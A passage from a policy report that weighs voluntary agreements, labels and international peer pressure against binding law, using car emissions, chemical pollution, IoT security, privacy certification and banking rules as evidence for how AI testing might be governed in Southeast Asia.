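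The Commission and ACEA monitored progress jointly, and the Commission published a report each year. ACEA supplied only combined figures, without results for individual companies. Monitoring became more independent from 2000, when the EU set up its own scheme for collecting data on new cars and the Commission brought in the European Environment Agency. DieselNet gives these yearly averages, in grams per kilometre on the official test:

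| Year | ACEA | JAMA | KAMA | All new cars, EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 169.2 | 179.6 | 184.2 | 172.2 |
| 2001 | 167.0 | 176.6 | 185.5 | 169.7 |
| 2002 | 164.4 | 173.7 | 183.5 | 167.2 |
| 2003 | 162.5 | 172.0 | 178.7 | 165.5 |
| 2004 | 160.7 | 169.7 | 167.5 | 163.4 |
| 2005 | 160.0 | 166.2 | 166.6 | 162.4 |
| 2006 | 159.7 | 161.4 | 164.3 | 161.3 |
| 2007 | 157.0 | 159.5 | 161.1 | 158.7 |
| 2008 | 152.3 | 153.7 | 151.5 | 153.6 |
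| 2009 | 145.1 | 142.6 | 141.8 | 145.7 |

ACEA's members beat their interim target in 2003, but their average emissions fell by only one gram of CO2 per kilometre between 2004 and 2006. They missed the 2008 target by 12 g/km, having made about 73% of the promised cut. The Japanese and Korean manufacturers came much closer to their 2009 target but also missed it.

The threat seems to have lost force once the carmakers had signed. PSA's staff still expected the Commission to propose a law if the industry acted in bad faith, with some reason, since the EU turned a similar agreement on pedestrian safety into a directive in 2003. But Quandt (2010), who interviewed Swiss and German car experts, reports that the EU postponed strict CO2 legislation several times, particularly under pressure from German premium brands. The campaign group Transport & Environment says in *How Clean are Europe's Cars?*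 (2009) that it became clear in about 2006 that the agreement would fail. By then the carmakers had gone eight years without a binding limit on CO2.

### Regulation 443/2009 and its share of the credit

In February 2007 the Commission announced that it would propose binding limits. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) set an average of 130 g for new cars, phased in between 2012 and 2015, and 95 g from 2020. Each manufacturer received its own target, adjusted for the weight of its cars, though companies could pool their results. A manufacturer over its target had to pay a premium on every new car registered that year. The premium per car was €5 for the first gram over the target, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each further gram. From 2019 it was €95 for every gram, so a company that registered a million cars at 10 g over its target would owe €950 million.

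The ACEA average fell by 11.9 g between 2007 and 2009, more than in the six years from 2000 to 2006, and before anyone could owe a premium. The model predicts this kind of fall when *p* rises from doubtful to nearly certain. But oil prices also reached a record in 2008, several countries introduced CO2-based car taxes, and a recession followed, so the threat of legislation can't explain the whole fall.

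The Commission later hired the consultancy Ricardo-AEA to evaluate the regulation. Ricardo-AEA estimated that more than 65% of the reduction in car emissions was due to the regulation, 22% to the voluntary agreement, 11% to improvements that would have happened anyway and 2% to the growing share of diesel cars (Kollamthodi, 2015, *Evaluation of Regulations 443/2009 and 510/2011 on the reduction of CO2 emissions*).

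Like the chart's other percentages, the 22% is a share of a fall in exhaust emissions on the official test, not of all progress since 1995 or of the agreement's target. The chart gives no start or end year, but the presentation measures costs and savings for cars registered between 2007 and 2013, and the shares fit that period well. The average for all new cars fell by 1.9 g a year from 2000 to 2007. At that pace, it would have fallen by another 11.6 g by 2013. It actually fell by 32.1 g, to 126.6 g, so the old trend would account for 36% of the total, close to the chart's 35% for everything apart from the regulation.

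The match suggests, but does not prove, that the 22% represents progress the voluntary agreement would have kept producing after 2007. If so, it is weak evidence of what the agreement achieved while it was in force. The figure also depends on how much of the old trend the agreement had caused. Mock (2018), in *The role of standards in reducing CO2 emissions of passenger cars*, treats the whole pre-2009 trend as what would have happened without a mandatory standard. Ricardo-AEA divides a similar trend between the agreement and ordinary technical progress, and a different division would change the 22%. Kollamthodi also acknowledges that fuel prices, national taxes and changes in the kinds of cars people bought may have played a part, but none of them has a share in the chart.

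A bigger problem with both the agreement and the regulation is that the official test became a poor guide to emissions on real roads. Mock, of the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, estimates that real-world emissions of new cars did not improve between 2001 and 2008. The official average fell by about 16 g over the same years. After the EU adopted the regulation, official figures improved by 3.8% a year and real-world emissions by only about 1% a year. Carmakers had exploited loopholes in the test, and by 2016 a typical new car emitted over 40% more on the road than its official figure, up from about 9% more in 2001.

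The law did better than the agreement, but by much less than the official figures imply. Penalties gave manufacturers a stronger reason both to improve their cars and to game the test. A government that made an AI toolkit compulsory would create the same incentives, so it would need to check test results against how products behave after launch.

The industry had also overestimated the cost of a mandate, or at least overstated it. In 1998 consultants working for ACEA warned that a 120 g standard would threaten 700,000 jobs. The EU did not impose that standard, but manufacturers had reached 126.6 g by 2013. Kollamthodi puts the cost at €183 per car, compared with a 2007 forecast of €430 to €984. In the model, a firm that believes a mandate will be expensive accepts a tougher voluntary target. But it also has an incentive to tell the regulator that the voluntary target is unaffordable, and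 the regulator may find it hard to know which costs are real.

### Schemes with little threat behind them

A large US programme from the 1990s comes close to the bottom row of the model's table. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited companies to join the 33/50 Program, which aimed to cut releases and transfers of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011) reports that about 1,300 companies joined. They were roughly one in six of those invited, but they had produced over 60% of the 1988 emissions.

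Companies faced no penalty for staying out or leaving, and members did not have to set a numerical target. The EPA offered publicity, certificates and a chance to share technical information. It also promised that a company's decision about taking part would not affect how closely the agency enforced existing law (quoted in Innes and Sam, 2008).

The EPA announced that the country had reached the 50% goal in 1994, a year early. But the baseline was 1988, three years before the programme began, so the total included reductions made before any company had joined. Early academic work was favourable. In 1999 Khanna and Damon, who studied the US chemical industry and tried to correct for companies' choice to join, credited the programme with a significant fall in releases between 1991 and 1993.

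Later studies were less encouraging. Vidovic and Khanna examined 2,034 plants owned by 197 companies that had joined. Only some of those plants had made their own commitments to the EPA. Emissions fell over the period, but the researchers found no link between a plant's commitment and the decline. The data came from a compulsory register of toxic releases, so members could not improve their record by choosing what to disclose.

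Their comparison could miss an effect if a company's head office joined and then told all its plants to cut emissions, because plants with and without their own commitments would improve together. Gamper-Rabindran (2006) reached the same conclusion as Vidovic and Khanna, but Bi and Khanna (2009) found that participating plants did reduce their emissions. Both the 2006 and 2009 studies found that plants with more inspections or penalties under the Clean Air Act were more likely to join, so even here the law may have had some influence. On balance, the evidence doesn't support the EPA's early claim of success, though it doesn't rule out a small effect.

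The 2003 review *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy*, by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), found much the same. Participants had met most of the targets in the schemes it covered, but in only a few cases had the environment improved much more than it would have anyway. The review concluded that many schemes would perform better if participants faced a real threat of other measures. Meeting a target is therefore weak evidence that a scheme works. The 33/50 Program reached its goal, for example, but there is little sign that it caused the reduction. ACEA missed its goal, which the threat of a directive had made considerably more ambitious.

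Governments may also choose voluntary schemes when they cannot legislate. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, suggests that programmes offering publicity and modest technical help may be weak tools that governments fall back on when political opposition rules out a tax. Companies can usually see that opposition too. In such cases, the choice of a voluntary scheme is a sign that *p* is low.

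### Starting early and preparing a law

Defenders of voluntary action can fairly reply that a perfect law was not available in 1998. Governments had already rejected two tax proposals, and the carmakers' agreement began 11 years before the regulation and 14 years before the first premiums. If a directive had only a one-in-four chance of passing, an agreement certain to achieve half as much would have been a sensible choice.

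The agreement also made the 2009 regulation easier to write. The regulation drew on the monitoring scheme that the EU had established in 2000 and used the same kind of measurement that manufacturers had accepted under their voluntary commitments, so legislators did not have to spend years arguing about how to measure a car's emissions before limiting them. Similarly, a testing toolkit could give an AI regulator a method, past results and trained testers. However, the car test's later failure shows that a law can also inherit a voluntary method's flaws.

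The claim about timing is more doubtful. Carmakers accepted the agreement because it spared them a directive, and T&E's *Mandatory limits reduce prices* argues that it kept mandatory standards out. The EU passed legislation on other exhaust pollutants in 1998, and the European Parliament made it stricter. Perhaps it could have done the same for CO2, although the failed tax proposals suggest that governments would have resisted. An agreement is less likely to cause delay if legislators decide in advance what happens if it fails, for example by passing a law that takes effect automatically if the industry misses an interim target. The carmakers met their interim target in 2003, so such a law would have needed a second check in about 2005, when progress had stalled.

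In Southeast Asia, the threat of AI legislation has been credible in some countries but barely credible for the region as a whole. ASEAN has no legislature, so *p* is close to zero for a regional mandate on companies. Vietnam already has its law, and *p* is higher in Malaysia, which has promised a bill, than in Indonesia. A Malaysian bank therefore has more reason than an Indonesian one to start testing now, though it can only guess what a mandate would cost until it sees the bill. The threat is weaker against a foreign developer, which can leave the market. Suppose a law would cost a Californian developer $20 million a year to obey, but the developer makes only $4 million a year in profit in that country. It would withdraw, so even if the law were certain to pass, the threat could not induce it to spend more than $4 million a year on voluntary testing. A joint ASEAN law would put more profit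 at stake, but it is the least likely to pass. AI laws in US states may influence developers more because they affect their home market. So far, the prospect of legislation has probably given banks and other local deployers in a few countries some reason to prepare, but it has given frontier developers little reason to change what they release in the region.

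## Labels and certificates in the environment and cybersecurity

Where legislation is unlikely, customers may still give companies a reason to test their products. A label shows buyers which companies have met a standard, so a company can benefit from meeting it. Chemical manufacturers and makers of connected devices have both tried this, and researchers have measured the results.

### How a label can bind without a law

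Suppose buyers will pay $10 more for a home camera with a security label, and meeting the label's standard costs the maker $6 a camera. A maker that complies gains $4. A maker that gets the label without doing the work gains the full $10, unless an auditor catches it and withdraws the label. If the auditor catches a share *q* of the cheats, cheating earns (1 − *q*) × $10 on average. Complying pays at least as well only if:

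*q* ≥ cost of compliance ÷ reward from the label

In this case, the auditor has to catch at least 60% of cheats. A penalty lowers that share because cheats then have more to lose. If a maker that was caught also had to pay $20 per camera, catching 20% would be enough.

Weak audits reduce the reward too. If buyers learn that only half of the labelled cameras are secure, they may pay only $5 for the label, which is less than the $6 it costs to earn honestly. Careful makers then drop out, and the label becomes worthless. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, distinguish two ways this can start. Poor performers may join to hide among good ones (adverse selection), or members may formally adopt a standard without doing the work it requires (moral hazard).

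A label also fails if neither buyers nor anyone else rewards firms for having it. Only makers that already meet the standard will then apply, which is the selection effect again. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, count regulators, investors, neighbours and environmental groups among those who may treat a certified firm better. They add that a label loses value once nearly every firm has it.

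### Responsible Care

The US Chemical Manufacturers Association created the Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public tended to blame the whole industry for such disasters, and the share of people who viewed it favourably fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

The association made the programme a condition of membership. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. The pollution code required companies to keep reducing waste without stating by how much, so a company could comply by using less office paper or redesigning a production process. Chief executives signed an annual self-assessment, which no outsider had to verify. When King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the codes.

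King and Lenox studied 3,606 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996, using the compulsory US register of toxic releases. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for a plant of its size and type. Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to join Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, as were larger and better-known companies. The heavier polluters may have joined to look responsible, but they also had the most to learn from other members.

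Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The gap on the relative measure was 0.045 points a year, about a ninth of a standard deviation. This gap was no longer statistically significant when the researchers controlled for fixed differences between companies, which relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. They therefore hesitate to conclude that the programme made members worse, but are more confident that it did not make them better.

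A second comparison includes the years before the programme. After 1990, the annual rate of improvement in total toxic emissions rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have directed public attention towards companies outside it. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully in the early years. If so, they may have been cleaner than they looked, with fewer easy cuts left to make.

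*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) covers a longer period, 1988 to 2001, and corrects for companies' choice to join. It estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants owned by non-members. Pollution in the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equals roughly four years of progress. Members could still report large reductions because the whole industry was getting cleaner.

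In 2005 the association, by then renamed the American Chemistry Council, made outside certification compulsory. This change is a fairly direct test of whether audits would make the program work. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* covers 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and reports no statistically discernible average effect on emissions. In an earlier draft, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) found that members' emissions stayed higher than non-members' throughout and fell no faster after 2005. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic found no significant effect on accidents either.

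The Responsible Care programme is still running. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo third-party audits and that members' hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6% since 2017. It gives no figures for non-members, so the fall is weak evidence that the programme works.

### ISO 14001 and the role of audits

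ISO 14001 is an environmental management standard that the International Organization for Standardization launched in 1996. To earn a certificate, a plant reviews its environmental practices, plans improvements and assigns responsibility for them. Like Responsible Care, the standard sets no emissions limit. A company may declare its own compliance, but certified plants pay an outside auditor and undergo annual checks. In the early 2000s, setting up the system and having it audited cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per plant.

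Potoski and Prakash compared 151 certified US plants with 3,558 uncertified ones. They measured the proportion of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed each plant as breaking clean air rules. Plants with middling compliance records were the most likely to get certified, so the researchers estimated each plant's chance of certification from characteristics such as its past violations, emissions, size and inspections, and used that estimate to correct the comparison. They concluded that certification cut the share of time a plant spent out of compliance by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year.

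Most of that effect comes from the correction. On average, certified plants were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and uncertified plants 12.5%, a difference of only about four days a year. The larger estimate is right if the model correctly accounts for why plants joined. Potoski and Prakash acknowledge that other voluntary programmes, on which they had no data, may explain some of the effect.

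A plant may comply better with the procedural terms of its permit without polluting less, and the evidence on emissions is less clear than the evidence on compliance. Nemati, Zheng and Hu (2019), in *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance*, studied toxic releases by US makers of transport equipment and concluded that encouraging certification might work for large firms. Potoski and Prakash (2014), in *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law*, found that the standard's effect on pollution depends on how strict a country's own regulations are. The same certificate could therefore have different effects in Singapore and Laos.

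Independent audits may explain part of the difference between the two schemes, but probably not most of it. Potoski and Prakash suggest that audits stopped certified plants from shirking, and the regulators and managers they interviewed often made the same point. But the researchers did not compare audited plants with plants that had declared their own compliance, so they could not measure the effect of the audits. When Responsible Care added audits, emissions did not fall noticeably faster. An auditor who checks that a plant has a management system can pass the plant without checking whether it pollutes less.

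The rewards for joining also differed. Ford required its suppliers to obtain ISO 14001 certification, so suppliers without it risked losing Ford as a customer. State and federal regulators told Potoski and Prakash that they regarded certification as a sign of commitment. Potoski and Prakash also interviewed three plant managers, only one of whom described certification as a signal to consumers. Responsible Care offered fewer such rewards, since it was meant to protect the whole industry's reputation and each member could benefit from the others' efforts.

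King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the US nuclear industry's safety body. The institute has twice shown its assessments of a member to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. This gave the institute a serious penalty that the chemical association behind Responsible Care lacked. King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, that effective programmes discipline members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and also use impartial checks.

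### Singapore's Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme

Singapore has used a label in a market much closer to AI. Its Cyber Security Agency (CSA) launched the Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme in 2020 for connected consumer devices, such as cameras, lights and routers. In the foreword to the scheme, the CSA says the label should help consumers choose safer products and manufacturers stand out from competitors. To encourage early applications, the agency waived its fees until October 2021.

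The label has four levels, each building on the one below.

| Level | What it adds | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unique default passwords, a process for handling security flaws, software updates | The maker declares compliance and sends evidence to CSA |
| 2 | Secure communications, secure storage of sensitive data, stronger authentication | The maker declares compliance and sends evidence to CSA |
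| 3 | Analysis of the device's compiled software | An approved laboratory |
| 4 | Attempts to break into the device | An approved laboratory |

The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Government to Raise Cybersecurity Labelling Requirements for Residential Routers (Factsheet)* (2026) reports that 870 products had earned a label by mid-February 2026. The product list in the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT* had 516 entries that month. The list may be shorter because labels expire, typically after three years, or because one entry can cover several models.

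The total of 870 overstates voluntary demand, because every home router sold in Singapore must meet Level 1. Products that exceed the legal minimum are better evidence of voluntary demand. Asus, for example, obtained a Level 2 label for a router in February 2026, while TP-Link obtained Level 1 for another. Asus may have wanted an advantage over its competitors, or the router may already have met the higher standard.

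In March 2026 the ministry announced that it would raise the minimum for home routers to Level 2, with new rules due by the end of 2027. It cited a global operation in 2025 that found more than 2,700 infected devices in Singapore, including routers. Attackers had added them to a botnet, a network of hijacked devices that can flood other systems with traffic. The owner of an infected router may not notice anything wrong, because the attack often harms someone else. Buyers therefore have little reason to pay extra for protection, so makers would gain too little from even a well-audited label. This is a good argument for making the basic levels compulsory.

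There is little evidence on the label's effect. According to Cybersecurity Magazine, Singapore judges the scheme by the number of labelled products, their movement to higher levels and consumers' awareness of the label. Movement to higher levels could reflect real improvements, but none of these measures shows how often hackers break into labelled devices compared with similar unlabelled ones, or how much more buyers will pay for a labelled device.

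Recognition by other countries gives manufacturers another reason to apply. Japan became Singapore's fifth mutual recognition partner on 1 June 2026, after Finland, Germany, South Korea and the United Kingdom. By then, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore had received applications for more than 1,000 products (*Singapore Signs Memorandum of Cooperation with Japan on Mutual Recognition*).

The agreements vary in how much credit they give to another country's label. South Korea requires laboratory tests at every level of its scheme. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Singapore Signs Mutual Recognition Arrangements with Republic of Korea and Germany* lists Korea's middle level as equivalent to Singapore's Level 3, where laboratory testing begins. Japan gives less credit. *Regarding Mutual Recognition Application for Singapore CLS & JC-STAR*, from IPA, the agency that runs Japan's label,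 states that a Singaporean label only partly meets the criteria for Japan's first level, so applicants can skip the matching checklist items but must complete the rest.

The British agreement goes furthest. Since January 2026 the UK has treated products with the Singaporean label as complying with its own security law (Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, *Singapore Signs MoU with the United Kingdom on Cooperation on Mutual Recognition*, 2025). A manufacturer can therefore meet a legal duty in Britain with a label that is voluntary for cameras sold in Singapore. None of the five partners is an ASEAN member, so these agreements give manufacturers no comparable recognition in Malaysia or Vietnam.

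### The UK code and the duty that followed

The British law grew out of a voluntary code that the UK government published in October 2018, which set out 13 guidelines for the security of connected consumer devices. One guideline was that manufacturers should publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which explains how someone who finds a security flaw can report it. Such a policy takes little effort to write, and outsiders can easily check whether a company has one.

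The security consultancy Copper Horse has counted these policies every year since 2018. Panesar, Neve and colleagues (2026), in *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2025*, give the share of manufacturers worldwide that had one:

| 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.7% | 13.3% | 18.9% | 21.6% | 27.1% | 24.0% | 35.6% | 40.5% |

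More than a year after the code appeared, IoT Alliance Australia's *IoTSF makes a case for mandatory consumer IoT security* (2020) reported that 86.7% of the 330 manufacturers surveyed had no way for people to report flaws. By 2022 almost three-quarters still had none. The voluntary code may have led some manufacturers to add a reporting channel, but after four years most had not, even though such a channel is cheap and useful.

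The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (PSTI) Act, which took effect in April 2024, turned three of the code's recommendations into legal duties, covering passwords, the reporting of flaws and information about how long a product will receive security updates. The share of manufacturers with a policy rose by almost 12 percentage points in 2024. But the average rise from 2022 to 2025 was about 4.5 points a year, hardly more than the 4.4 points a year before 2022. The researchers greatly expanded their sample in 2023, which lowered that year's figure and makes the periods hard to compare. The survey also includes manufacturers that may not sell in Britain.

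The content of the policies is better evidence of the law's influence. The Act requires manufacturers to state when they will respond to a report. The share of manufacturers with both a policy and a timetable more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, and reached 27.7% in 2025. Some of the new policies refer directly to the Act, and others are in the legal compliance sections of company websites. The law probably prompted at least these companies to act.

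The researchers also looked at the manufacturers of popular devices sold by large retailers. The table shows the share of these manufacturers with a disclosure policy, calculated from each retailer's results.

| Shops in | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| UK | 73% | 86% |
| Rest of Europe | 61% | 77% |
| US | 45% | 78% |

British shops had the highest share in both years, but American shops improved the most, even though the Act doesn't apply to them. Part of that rise may come from a change in sampling. At Walmart, for example, the researchers checked 29 manufacturers in 2024 and only 15 in 2025. The British duty may also have contributed to the rise, since a global brand that writes a policy for Britain can publish it everywhere. It isn't possible to tell from these figures how much each factor mattered.

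Retailers seem to have a large influence on whether manufacturers adopt a vulnerability disclosure policy. The IoT Security Foundation's *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2024* (2024) notes that British retailers are now also liable under the Act. In 2025, every manufacturer in the samples from Currys, John Lewis and Argos had a policy, compared with 60% at Amazon UK. A large shop can put more pressure on a manufacturer than one customer can, because it can refuse to stock a product. Small and new brands are harder to reach. Of the 68 manufacturers that Panesar and colleagues added in 2025, only 16 had a policy.

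Having a policy is only a change in process. Tefal printed the address of its policy in product manuals, but by 2025 the link no longer worked. In 2018 a researcher used the City of York Council's reporting procedure to disclose a flaw in its recycling app, and the council reported the researcher to the police. A manufacturer can meet a legal duty to publish a policy without fixing a single device, so the number of policies is weak evidence of how secure the devices are.

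### APEC's Cross-Border Privacy Rules

In 2011, leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) endorsed the Cross-Border Privacy Rules, a regional certification system meant to let companies show that they protect personal data when they move it between member economies. Only nine of APEC's 21 members joined. Two of the nine, Singapore and the Philippines, belong to ASEAN.

A company that wants a certificate applies to an accountability agent, a private or public body that APEC economies have approved. The agent checks the company's policies against the programme's requirements, handles complaints and reviews the certificate each year. If a company breaks its promises, a national authority can act under domestic law. In 2016, for example, the US Federal Trade Commission settled with Vipvape, a vaporiser maker that had falsely claimed to be certified.

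The system therefore has the outside checks and legal penalties that Responsible Care lacked, yet only a few dozen companies obtained certificates in its first decade. The main problem appears to be that companies gain little from certification. A certificate does not replace compliance with each country's privacy law, and it does not satisfy the European Union's rules on data transfers. Companies can often use standard contracts instead, which work in more countries. Few consumers have heard of the certificate. Singapore made it more valuable in 2020 by accepting it as a legal basis for sending personal data abroad, but recognition by one country has a limited effect.

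The audits had a weakness too, because companies usually choose and pay the agent that audits them. In 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe, which had become the first accountability agent a year earlier, had skipped more than 1,000 annual reviews for its privacy seals between 2006 and 2013. The case, which TRUSTe settled, concerned its wider seal business, but it shows why auditors also need oversight.

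In 2022 several participants set up the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules Forum to open the system to countries outside APEC. More members would make each certificate useful in more places, which would increase the reward for certification without changing the standard.

### What an AI testing label would need

An AI label would first need to show a result that buyers could understand. Singapore's toolkits let each company set its own thresholds, so buyers would learn little about quality from a label that meant only "tested". Levels like those for connected devices, with separate criteria for different uses of AI, would be more useful.

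The label would also have to identify the version tested and expire when the system changed substantially, rather than after a fixed three years. The auditor would need to retest products after launch, preferably without warning and with prompts the company had not seen. Otherwise, companies could prepare for the test much as European carmakers did.

Singapore's accreditation of AI testers supplies part of the audit but no penalty for a company that misuses a result. A public register of current labels would help buyers detect false claims, and consumer protection law could punish companies that make them. The body that runs the label would also need the power to withdraw it, and would have to use that power occasionally for companies to take it seriously.

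Demand is the least certain part. Participants in Singapore's 2025 pilot asked for accredited testers, which suggests that some deployers want assurance they can trust. But they did not have to show that they would pay more for a tested product or reject an untested one. Companies have also begun to seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced its certificate in January 2025, presumably expecting some customers to value it. Like an ISO 14001 certificate, however, it covers a management system and does not show how a particular model performed.

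The most promising buyers are large organisations. A bank or health ministry can require a label in its contracts, as Ford did with its suppliers, and can ask to see the full test report. If several ASEAN governments accepted the same label when they bought AI systems, a developer could spread the cost of one test across several markets.

Even large buyers will pay mainly for protection against their own losses. A bank has much more reason to pay extra for a chatbot that quotes the right fees than for one that refuses to help a stranger attack someone else's network.

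## Pressure between governments in banking, money laundering and forest-fire haze

Customers will rarely pay a company to avoid harming strangers, so preventing the harm is usually left to governments. When the strangers live abroad, their government has to persuade the company's own government to act. It can review the other country's rules and publish the result, put the country on a list of those that fall short, or restrict its firms' access to markets. Banking, money laundering and forest fires provide several decades of evidence on how well such pressure works.

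The pressure reaches a firm only indirectly. A bad review may lead a finance ministry to tighten its rules, a supervisor to enforce them, and a bank to turn away a customer it would otherwise have accepted. Any of these steps can fail. A parliament can pass a law that nobody enforces, and a bank can buy new compliance software and keep serving the same customers.

### The Basel capital standards

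The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, issued its first standard on bank capital in 1988. Capital is money, mostly from shareholders, that absorbs a bank's losses before its depositors lose anything. The standard required banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. Company loans counted in full and home mortgages counted for half, so a bank needed $8 million of capital for $100 million of company loans, but only $4 million for the same amount of mortgages.

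The committee's decisions have no legal force under its charter. Members commit to writing the standards into national rules, which their own supervisors enforce. Indonesia and Singapore are the only ASEAN countries on the committee. Even so, more than 100 countries adopted the 1988 standard, most of which had played no part in writing it.

Access to markets explains much of this. In January 1987 US and British regulators agreed a capital standard between themselves. Japan and other countries had reason to fear that their banks would lose access to New York and London if they fell short of it, and the Basel Committee published its own proposal that December. Since 1991 US law has also required the Federal Reserve, before approving a foreign bank's branch, to consider whether the bank's home supervisor oversees it properly. Investors and rating agencies compare banks by their Basel ratios,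 so a Vietnamese bank that used another measure might pay more to borrow, whatever the law there required.

There is fairly good evidence that banks changed their conduct. Large banks in the leading industrial economies raised their average capital ratio from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. In *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour*, a research review for the committee, Jackson and colleagues (1999) concluded that the minimum had probably pushed weaker banks to raise their ratios, but they could not rule out that investors would have demanded some of the increase anyway.

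But adoption was often shallower than it looked. In *Governing Finance*, Walter (2008) describes "mock compliance" in East Asia after the financial crisis of 1997, when governments adopted international standards under outside pressure and then let banks avoid the expensive parts. Suppose a bank has $8 million of capital and $100 million of company loans, of which $5 million will never be repaid. If its supervisor lets it postpone the loss, it reports a capital ratio of 8%. If it wrote off the bad loans, it would have $3 million of capital against $95 million of loans, or 3.2%. Jones and Zeitz (2017) found in *The Limits of Globalizing Basel Banking Standards* that countries outside the committee also adopted the later, more complex standards selectively.

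Since 2012 the committee has reviewed its members' rules and published grades. In 2014 it gave the European Union the second-lowest of four grades, "materially non-compliant", partly because EU law exempted banks from holding capital against some risks in their derivatives contracts. The EU kept the exemption, and no government shut out European banks over it. Peer review works much less well when other countries need access to the market under review.

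Banks' reported numbers were also hard to compare. Later versions of the standard let large banks estimate risk with their own models. In 2013 the committee compared how banks rated the same hypothetical loans, and found that differences between their models could move a reported 10% capital ratio by up to two percentage points in either direction. It later limited how far the models could reduce a bank's capital requirement. Companies that test AI with their own prompts and thresholds have at least as much freedom, and no committee compares their results.

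### How a grey-listing reaches a bank

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 group of large economies set up in 1989, relies much more openly on public lists. Its 40 recommendations against money laundering and terrorist financing include requiring banks to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. The recommendations are not a treaty, but nearly every country has committed to them, either as a FATF member or through one of nine regional bodies. All ASEAN members belong to one of these, the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering.

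Assessors from other countries read the laws of the country under review, visit it and interview officials and banks. They score it on each recommendation and, separately, on how well its system works in practice. A country with poor enough scores becomes a candidate for listing. In the fourth round of reviews, poor marks on 20 of the 40 recommendations were enough. The country then usually had a year to improve before FATF decided whether to list it.

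The "grey list" covers countries that have agreed a plan with FATF to fix their weaknesses. The "black list" covers those that have done too little, and FATF asks other countries to treat them with extra caution or apply countermeasures. In October 2026 FATF took four countries off the grey list but kept Vietnam on it and warned the country about slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*). Myanmar remained on the black list with Iran and North Korea.

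National regulators pass the lists on to banks. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reproduces a notice in which a US Treasury unit told American financial institutions to consider FATF's position when reviewing their obligations and risk policies. A New York bank that handles dollar payments for a bank in Hanoi may then ask more questions about each payment, raise its fees or close the account. The Hanoi bank has to examine its own customers more closely to keep the account, even though FATF has no power to order either bank to do anything.

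The Philippines went through most of this sequence. FATF had given it until February 2021 to fix its rules. In January the Philippine Congress extended the anti-money-laundering law to property developers, property brokers and offshore gambling companies, requiring them to check their customers. FATF also wanted to see enforcement, so it grey-listed the country that June and did not remove it until February 2025.

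Political scientist Julia Morse looked for the same pattern across countries in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019). Morse argues that a list can influence governments through banks and investors if those banks and investors trust the organisation behind it and the listed countries compete for capital. She found that listed countries were quicker to criminalise terrorist financing in line with FATF's standard. Selection is less of a worry here than with voluntary labels, because countries do not choose to be listed. But a government that has just promised FATF a new law is more likely both to be on the grey list and to pass the law, so the promise may explain some of the difference.

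### Estimates of the cost of listing

Governments would have good reason to fear the list if it drove away money. Morse estimated that listing reduced what a country's banks owed to foreign lenders by around 15%, but gaps in the economic data left only ten listed countries in that calculation. When the sample includes all 47 countries that FATF listed during the period, and 88 that it never listed, the estimated fall is under 3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

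In an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) studied all kinds of investment into emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017. A country's finances may deteriorate for many reasons around the time of a listing, so the researchers collected 2,842 possible control variables, including interest rates, exchange rates and credit ratings. They used a statistical method called lasso to find which of these predicted capital inflows and which predicted listing, then included both sets in an ordinary regression to separate their influence from the effect of listing.

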